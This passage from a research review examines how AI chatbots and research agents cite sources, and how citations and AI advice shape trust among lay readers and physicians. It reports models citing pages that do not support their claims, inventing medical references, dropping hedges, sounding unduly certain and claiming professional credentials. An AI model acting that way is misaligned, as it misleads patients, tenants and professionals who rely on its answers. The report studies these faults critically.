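These links nearly always led to a working page, usually on the right subject, so a reader would have to read the page closely to discover that it did not contain the claim. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5.

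Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain, so a true claim with the wrong link counted as a failure. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that cites once per paragraph may get too low a score.

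Searching more made the models' citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, in which several models search, take notes and pass them to a model that writes the report. A mistake was either a statement that the model's material did not support or a missing or incomplete citation. Components that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62%. Combining sources seems to be harder than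 summarising one, which would explain why more searching can do harm.

About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the model that coordinated the work and assembled the report. Roughly 31% of that model's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation errors. These shares are approximate because the automated labels matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

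*DeepTRACE* put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. GPT-5 cited sources more accurately in its deep research mode (79%) than with ordinary web search (31%). Citation accuracy in the other research modes was 72% for You.com, 62% for Microsoft Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50% in one place and 40% in another. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's, although the Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58%.

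A list of sources can itself be an authority cue. You.com's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two-thirds of them uncited. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes earlier research in which some systems fetched many pages and cited few. An audit that checked only citations would miss any cue that an answer took from the uncited pages.

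### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. Wu, Wu and colleagues split each response into statements and checked them against the sources the model had given, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

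These two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some responses, while many other responses are fully supported. If unsupported statements fell at random, a response with two statements would have a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of containing at least one, and a response with five statements would have an 83% chance. If they do cluster, a patient who checks one citation and finds it sound has some reason to trust the others in the same answer.

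An LLM judge did the checking. In an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the judge agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, the doctors agreed with one another less often than that.

Invented medical references seem to have become less common, though the evidence is mixed. In 2023, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* reported that 47% of ChatGPT's references did not exist. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines and received 2,736 references, of which 7.1% were invented. Only 49% were correct in every detail, and 37% gave a wrong PMID (PubMed's article identifier), which can take the reader to a different paper.

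Other recent results are much worse. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A model that rarely cites sources has few chances to invent them, so auditors also need to report how often each model cites.

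Rao and colleagues compared 32 academic fields and found that health had one of the highest rates of dead links. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, 17.4% of health links did not open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The health rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.1% and 5.3%.

### Legal research tools and legal claims

Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them, which should make invented cases less likely. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, tested three of these products. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and grounded in its sources. The table's last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that every answer that was neither accurate nor incomplete contained a hallucination.

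| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw | 41% | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 19% | 50% |

Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, and about half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. It appears almost as safe as Lexis+ AI only when the incomplete answers are counted too.

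Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer has more room for error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of at least one error, and one with twenty has a 64% chance. A rate per claim would be a fairer comparison of the tools, but a lawyer who relies on the whole answer needs to know the rate per answer. The study is more than two years old, and the error rates of the current products may be very different.

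Legal sources are harder to check than most because the law varies by place and changes over time. A statute may exist and contain the words a model attributes to it, yet be out of force or apply only in another country. Magesh and colleagues found slightly more hallucinations on questions that depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, though the rates were also high on general questions.

Audits of links miss many legitimacy cues. Onweller and colleagues used software that picks out links and numbered references, and Rao and colleagues used software that picks out web addresses. Neither audit would detect the error if a chatbot wrote "Under section 48, you are entitled to your full deposit", with no link or reference, and section 48 dealt with something else. To measure how often models assert statutes or rights without basis, an auditor would have to search each answer for legal claims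 and look up every one, whether or not the model had cited a source.

The same applies to professional credentials. A chatbot that writes "as a licensed therapist, I recommend" claims authority for itself without citing a page that auditors could check. Auditors would need to search for such statements separately, including in conversations where the user has asked the chatbot to play a professional, because a low rate of invented links is no evidence that either kind of claim is rare.

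### Lost hedges and missing disclaimers

A model can make a claim sound more authoritative without adding a source. Suppose a study of 80 patients concludes that a drug "may have reduced pain", and a chatbot writes "this drug reduces pain" with a link to the study. The chatbot has turned a possible effect in 80 people into a general fact, which the study does not support. Dropping the hedge has therefore created an unbacked cue, and an auditor who checks only whether the study is about the drug and pain will miss it.

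Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of research with the original abstracts and articles and with digests by experts. They found that the models tended to exaggerate claims and generalise too broadly, according to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the exaggeration may come from the text the model reads. Models can often read only a paper's abstract, because the full text is behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, including those on healthcare and electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where researchers usually explain the limits of their findings. In the humanities and social science journals, the strength of the claim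 differed little between sections.

Thelwall infers that a model relying on abstracts will sound too certain, but he did not test any model's answers. If he is right, the excess certainty would come from the abstract rather than the model, and an auditor who compared the answer only with the abstract would miss it.

Models also have trouble putting uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. For each prediction, the model chose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. They scored how consistently the phrases followed the numbers, with 1 as the best score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty.

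The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the numbers were. A patient couldn't use these phrases to tell a more certain estimate from a less certain one, although the models were not overconfident. The test probably exaggerates the problem because the score penalised models for leaving phrases unused. "Completely uncertain" was never a good description, since even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 with another measure of uncertainty.

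Models often sound sure when they choose their own words. Fortune (2025) reported a Columbia University study in which ChatGPT misidentified 134 news articles in 200 attempts and signalled doubt only 15 times, so at least 119 of the errors carried no warning. Tone also depends on the product. In *DeepTRACE*, an LLM judge rated more than 90% of the answers from Perplexity's ordinary search to debate questions as very confident, and more than 83% presented only one side. The research modes were often one-sided too, but fewer than 20% of their answers were both one-sided and strongly confident.

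Unlike a hedge about the evidence, a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" describes the speaker. Without one, advice about a dose can read like a clinician's even if the chatbot claims no credential. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes an audit of 250 health answers that five chatbots gave in February 2025. The researchers judged half of the answers problematic, yet the chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats or disclaimers, and refused only twice. The researchers designed the prompts to draw out misinformation, which probably raised the share of problematic answers.

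The audit covers a single month, so it cannot show whether disclaimers are disappearing. To find out, researchers would need to put the same questions to successive versions of each chatbot. They would also need to compare how often disclaimers appeared on good and bad advice.

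## Experiments with general readers

An unbacked citation does harm only if it changes what somebody believes or does. To test for this effect, researchers show people the same answer with and without citations and compare how much they trust it or how often they accept it. In two such experiments, researchers reported that citations increased trust even when the citations were bad. In a third, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because trusting an answer is different from acting on it and the experiments gave participants different opportunities to learn from the sources.

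### Citations and stated trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and invited each to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. The researchers found the addresses by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced these with addresses from other participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

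Ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. People seem to have responded to whether an answer had citations, and hardly at all to how many it had.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that proper citations added 0.39 points to an answer's rating. Random citations added 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. They do not test whether this gain differs from zero. With about 870 ratings in the random group and 1,064 in the group without citations, the standard error would be at least 0.11, so the gain could easily be due to chance. They did test the difference for answers whose random citations people had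 checked. These averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for answers without citations.

The gap between proper and random citations is also hard to explain. Both groups saw the same thing unless they moved the mouse over a citation number, and people checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. If those checks alone lowered the random group's average by 0.27 points, each one must have lowered a rating by about 2.7 points. The average of 7.55 is much higher than such a drop would produce. People also did not rate later answers lower after checking a random citation. The two groups may have differed by chance in how they used the scale. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

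People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves giving up monitoring them. On this view, people check an answer because they already doubt it. Checking could also create doubt, and the correlation alone cannot show which came first.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults, sampled to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine answers, taken from Google's AI search summaries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers alone and another saw them with clickable links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from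 1 to 7.

Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer by 0.12. For some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one and left the others alone. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. The result shows that readers did not react to a single bad link, but not that they would trust an answer with only bad links.

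Another test used a mistaken answer from Google about how governments fight inflation. The answer included measures for fighting deflation, and one of its links went to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The links still significantly raised trust in the answer.

The effects in both experiments are small. Li and Aral's effect of 0.09 points is equivalent to one reader in eleven moving up a full point and nobody else moving. It is about 1.5% of the length of the scale, compared with about 4% for proper citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. One reason for the difference may be that many people already have firm views on the questions Li and Aral chose. Links had no significant effect on trust in the answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. The average effect was larger among people without a college degree.

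Some features lowered trust. Colouring the text to show which statements other web pages supported reduced the score by 0.16 points, even though in half the cases the colours marked well-supported statements as well as doubtful ones.

### Sources and accepted answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured which answers people accepted, because a person can rate an answer highly and still not act on it. They gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, then gave their own answer. Each response was right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

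The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns are average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, when Theta was wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence in own final answer | Rating of Theta's justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
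| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. Many people who agreed with a wrong answer would have given it anyway, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

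Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This is the pattern to expect if sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the rows with explanations are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. This is only slightly below the 78.2% for answers with neither explanations nor sources, so the sources did little more than cancel the effect of the explanation.

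Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the wrong answers.

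### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues found both of the apparently conflicting results. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources made people less likely to agree with it, but people also rated the answer as better justified and were more confident in their own final answer. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they might have concluded, as the other two teams did, that sources make people trust answers too much. Some of the extra confidence may have been deserved, since people who had read a source and rejected the wrong answer had good reason to feel sure, but the answers rated as better justified were still wrong.

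The sources also differed. Kim and colleagues found that their sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one after reading a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the correct answer. Ding and colleagues' random addresses led to pages on unrelated subjects, and participants checked them by looking only at the address. In Li and Aral's experiment, most of the text was correct, so a reader who opened a good link would usually have found a reason to trust the answer more.

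None of the three experiments tested the fault that Onweller and colleagues found most often, a working link to a page that is on the right subject but does not contain the claim. Because such a page looks relevant and does not contradict the answer, a reader who skims it may become more confident than one who never opened it. The voters in *Search Arena*, who rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, may have mistaken such pages for support.

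The effect of sources also depends on whether people open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and people clicked in about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 19.5% of the time if they had no sources, 24.2% if they had sources but did not click, and still only 37.0% if they clicked.

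Based on these figures, clicking also appears to explain only part of the benefit. If the people who clicked would otherwise have done as well as those without sources, then clicking accounts for slightly more than half of the overall improvement. The rest came from people who opened nothing. They may have learned something from the links themselves, or they may have already known the answer and seen no need to look. The researchers did not assign people to click, so the data cannot separate these possibilities.

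Li and Aral's participants probably opened few links. Those who had links made an average of 0.33 more clicks per page than those who did not, or about one more for every three answers, and spent about six seconds longer on each page. In a field experiment, Google's AI summaries reduced outbound clicks by 38%. That figure covers visits to other websites in general and does not measure what share of a summary's own citations people check. It does suggest that a ready-made answer gives people less reason to look at the pages behind it, as Chaiken and Ledgerwood's account would predict for anyone already as confident as they wanted to be.

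A direct test would independently vary whether the answer is right, whether its sources support it, and whether the reader can open them. It would record both the reader's trust and the reader's final answer. If citations work mainly as a quick sign of quality, they should raise acceptance even when nobody can open them, but if they work by letting people check the answer, they should raise acceptance only when the links open.

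### Following the assistant itself

People may also follow a chatbot without considering its citations. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

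In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong.

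People consulted the chatbot on only about half the questions, so the averages include many answers given without it. When they did consult it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. In the second experiment, which compared people under time pressure with those who had no time limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice depended on it heavily. Without a time limit, these participants got 80.0% of questions right when the chatbot was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong.

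Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Even so, using the chatbot was not a mistake overall. If it is right half the time, the figures from the first experiment give an average score of about 51%, which is higher than the 45.8% for people working alone. More generally, if the chatbot is right with probability p, the expected score is:

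Accuracy = 0.710p + 0.315(1 − p)

This exceeds 45.8% whenever p is above 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have improved people's scores, because most people get these questions wrong by themselves. However, people followed the chatbot almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a chatbot of any accuracy.

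Shaw and Nave's experiments measure deference to the AI, not the effect of an authority cue. The researchers did not vary whether the chatbot cited a source or claimed a credential, and no participants received the same answers from a person or a textbook. The chatbot gave reasons with every answer, so some participants may have found the reasons convincing rather than deferring to the chatbot.

In most experiments of this kind, following the AI is at least partly sensible, because people expect it to be right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) looked for questions that a model would nearly always get wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which online text rarely mentions. The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer.

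In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI declined only 6% of the time. In the second, for which the researchers had prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, and the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%. Even unrequested advice can therefore discourage people from admitting that they do not know.

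People with AI were also less accurate and more confident than people without it. Without payment for accuracy, they got 10% of answers right, compared with 28% for people without AI, and rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30. When the researchers paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people with AI asked for advice less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people without it.

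The participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and on most subjects an AI's answer is better than a guess. The experiments do not show how much accuracy people lose in everyday use, but they do show a harm that is not captured by measuring how often people switch answers. A tenant might have admitted that she did not know whether her landlord could keep her deposit, and called an adviser. Once a chatbot has given her an answer, she may no longer think she needs to call.

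### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop following an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that its advice was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others.

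With feedback, people learned to distinguish between the assistants. They accepted 67% of the advice from the assistant that was always right and 21% of the advice from the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, they accepted 38% of the consistently right advice and 48% of the consistently wrong advice. The assistant's record made no reliable difference in this case, so people were not identifying the wrong assistant from its arguments alone.

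People who have learned from feedback that an assistant is unreliable can evidently still be persuaded by its fluent arguments on subjects they find difficult. The first experiment, with 123 students, ended with a question on which the participant had expressed little confidence. By then, the always-wrong assistant had been wrong four times and the participants had seen the correct answers. They rated it as often incorrect (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7), but it still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, compared with about 40% expected from random switching.

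Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were also much more likely to override wrong advice when they received immediate feedback and payment for accuracy. That experiment introduced the two together, but Jones and colleagues later varied feedback on its own and Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment, and their results suggest that both help. Feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory. The tenant will not learn the next day whether the chatbot was right, and she may never find out if she gives up her claim.

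Jones and colleagues also compared the model with other participants who acted as advisers. People accepted the model's advice 83% of the time and the humans' 65% of the time. The model and the humans each wrote their own arguments, so the difference may reflect the quality of the arguments rather than greater trust in machines.

### Credentials, reasons and unlabelled advice

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested whether 1,502 US adults judged the same advice differently depending on who appeared to give it. The researchers attributed the advice to a licensed human nurse, to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT. The advice concerned diet and cholesterol, chest pain, and whether to freeze one's eggs. Participants rated how credible it was and whether the patient should follow it.

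People found the advice more credible when it came from the human nurse than from either AI. But the content of the advice had an effect at least comparable to that of its source. In the diet and chest pain scenarios, some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, and others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People found the surprising advice less credible, especially in the chest pain scenario. A rule such as "if it sounds wrong, it probably is" can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

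Participants who were sceptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent, and the AI nurse as more competent, than other participants did. A sign of medical authority may lower their opinion of a source. The experiment probably overstates how much labels matter in ordinary reading, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the source, and many people who use a health website may not notice who wrote the advice.

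People can rate a human adviser more highly than an AI without being more likely to follow the human's advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. A language model had written all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to a human philosopher. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their judgements by about as much when they thought it came from an AI. In a second study, participants first saw the model give either sensible or inappropriate advice. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive its later advice was, much as in Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback.

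In a third study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI as long as nothing in its answer looks obviously wrong.

This interpretation is plausible, but a bare recommendation may instead have prompted participants to supply their own reasons, since people already know many of the reasons for and against helping someone. If so, they were thinking about the question rather than deferring. This is harder to do with factual questions, which may be why Kim and colleagues found that explanations did increase agreement. Asking participants to write down their reasons after receiving a bare recommendation would help distinguish the two interpretations.

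Eike Schneiders and colleagues studied legal advice, which is closer to the tenant's case. In three experiments with 288 people in total, published in 2025, they compared advice from lawyers with advice from a language model. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they said they were more willing to act on the model's. Since the advice was unlabelled, something in the writing must have appealed to them. In the last experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart more often than chance, so their preference did not depend on the texts being indistinguishable. The Missouri students similarly inferred expertise from the quality of an argument. The legal-advice experiments measured stated willingness to act, and they did not vary statute numbers or other legitimacy cues, so they cannot show whether legal wording was part of the appeal.

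### Advisers with an organisation behind them

Many people use language models through a bank, hospital, airline or government office. The organisation's name is a legitimacy cue, because a customer can reasonably assume that an airline's chatbot speaks for the airline. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research on how people respond to errors in such settings and found very few direct studies. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as quizzes and product searches with a general chatbot.

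Their review separates three steps that other researchers often merge: suspecting that an answer needs checking, checking it, and then relying on it or not. Each step can occur without the next. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and only two examined suspicion. So when people accept a wrong answer, researchers often cannot tell whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error. Each case would need a different remedy, since easier access to sources, for example, does not help someone who sees no reason to check.

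People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The models alone did better than the people who consulted them, and those people did no better than others using their ordinary resources. Accurate advice is not enough if people leave important details out of their questions or do not recognise the useful part of the answer.

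No experiment in the review varied the organisation's name while keeping the chatbot's answer the same. Showing people the same wrong answer about refunds on an airline's website and on an unbranded page would test whether the airline's name makes them less likely to check the answer.

### From source to model to person

In the experiments with citations and advisers, the researchers chose the answers that people saw, so they could not test whether a cue in a model's source material affects the reader's decision. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, came closer. They showed people either original product reviews or a language model's summaries of them, and asked whether they would buy the products. People said they would in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review.

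This experiment shows that a model can change a person's decision by rewriting a source. Summaries can make a mixed review sound more favourable, which would explain the result, though they are also shorter and easier to read. The purchases were hypothetical, and the researchers did not vary whether the reviews contained an authority cue. The result is therefore evidence that a model's wording affects decisions, but not that a model passes on the effect of a citation or statute number.

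Combining separate experiments gives a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. Suppose an invented statute number on a web page turns a chatbot's right answer into a wrong one on 30% of questions. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people's accuracy was 39.5 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. If readers responded the same way, the statute number would lower their accuracy by 0.30 × 39.5, or about 12 points, even if the chatbot never mentioned it.

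The estimate depends on the assumption that readers rely on the chatbot equally for all questions. A model is probably easiest to mislead on obscure points of law, where readers know little and may follow it more closely than they would on a puzzle about a bat and a ball. If so, the loss would be larger. It would be smaller if readers with real money at stake are more likely to consult someone else.

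Researchers could measure the effect by preparing two versions of a web page, one with the statute number and one without, and having a chatbot answer the tenant's question from each. They would randomly assign people to read one of the answers and decide whether to pursue the deposit. A third group would read the answer based on the page with the statute number, but with the number deleted from the answer. Comparing this group with the other two would separate the effect of seeing the number from the effect of other changes in the answer.

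## Experiments with professionals

Doctors, lawyers and officials usually know more than the general public about the questions they deal with at work. If Chaiken and Ledgerwood are right that people need knowledge to examine a message closely, professionals should rely less on cues in their own field, and a citation should be less likely to make them accept a wrong answer.

Studies of older image-reading aids give some reason to doubt this. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

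| Radiologist's experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment used a fictional product whose suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient depended on the readings. The figures therefore do not show how often radiologists make such errors at work.

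Professionals can also miss a problem because the aid missed it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers made the same kind of omission error that Skitka found among students watching gauges.

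Neither aid cited sources. A language model can cite them and explain its answer, which might help a professional catch an error or might make the error more convincing.

### Dermatologists and cited passages

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closest to testing how citations affect experts' decisions. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, marked each passage as supporting the answer or not, and kept or changed their own answer. They never learned which answers were right.

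Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight did not change and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows how often they adopted correct advice and resisted incorrect advice, split by whether they had judged at least one passage supportive.

| Physician's judgement of the passages | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
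|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for a wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they saw none. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer it does not establish. Onweller and colleagues found the same fault in many citations by research agents.

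The physicians' ratings did carry some information. They saw support in about 81% of the decisions where CORA was right and in 50% of those where it was wrong (calculated from the published percentages). CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions overall. By Bayes' rule, a supportive rating raised the chance that it was right to about 92%, while an unsupportive one lowered it to about 73%, so unsupportive ratings were more informative.

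When either the physician or CORA, but not both, had the right answer, the physicians would have scored higher by always following CORA, whether or not they had seen support. In the 144 such decisions where they had seen support, CORA was right in 121 (84%) and the physicians' final answers were right in 101 (70%). In the 75 where they had not, CORA was right in 50 and the physicians' final answers were right in 40. The physicians therefore did not necessarily trust CORA too much on average.

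82.6% of the physicians' answers were correct. Always following CORA would have raised this to 87.5%, and adopting all its correct advice while resisting all its errors would have raised it to 94%. To reach 94%, the physicians would have needed a better way to tell CORA's correct advice from its errors.

The lowest resistance figure in the table, 35%, is based on only 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. If physicians had kept their answers in three more of those decisions, the figure would have been 48%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 35% and 92%, but the true gap could be quite different.

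The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have rated them generously. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer may have been more willing both to see support in the passages and to change their minds. In either case, the rating would predict the change without causing it. To test for causation, Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the passages separately.

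The experiment had no comparison group without citations, so the gain in accuracy cannot be attributed to the citations either. Some of it may have come from CORA's answer alone, or from considering the question a second time.

Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported a wrong answer, so any support the physicians saw must have been illusory. This assumes that the exam's answer key was always right. Medical guidance changes, so a current guideline could support an answer that an older key marks as wrong.

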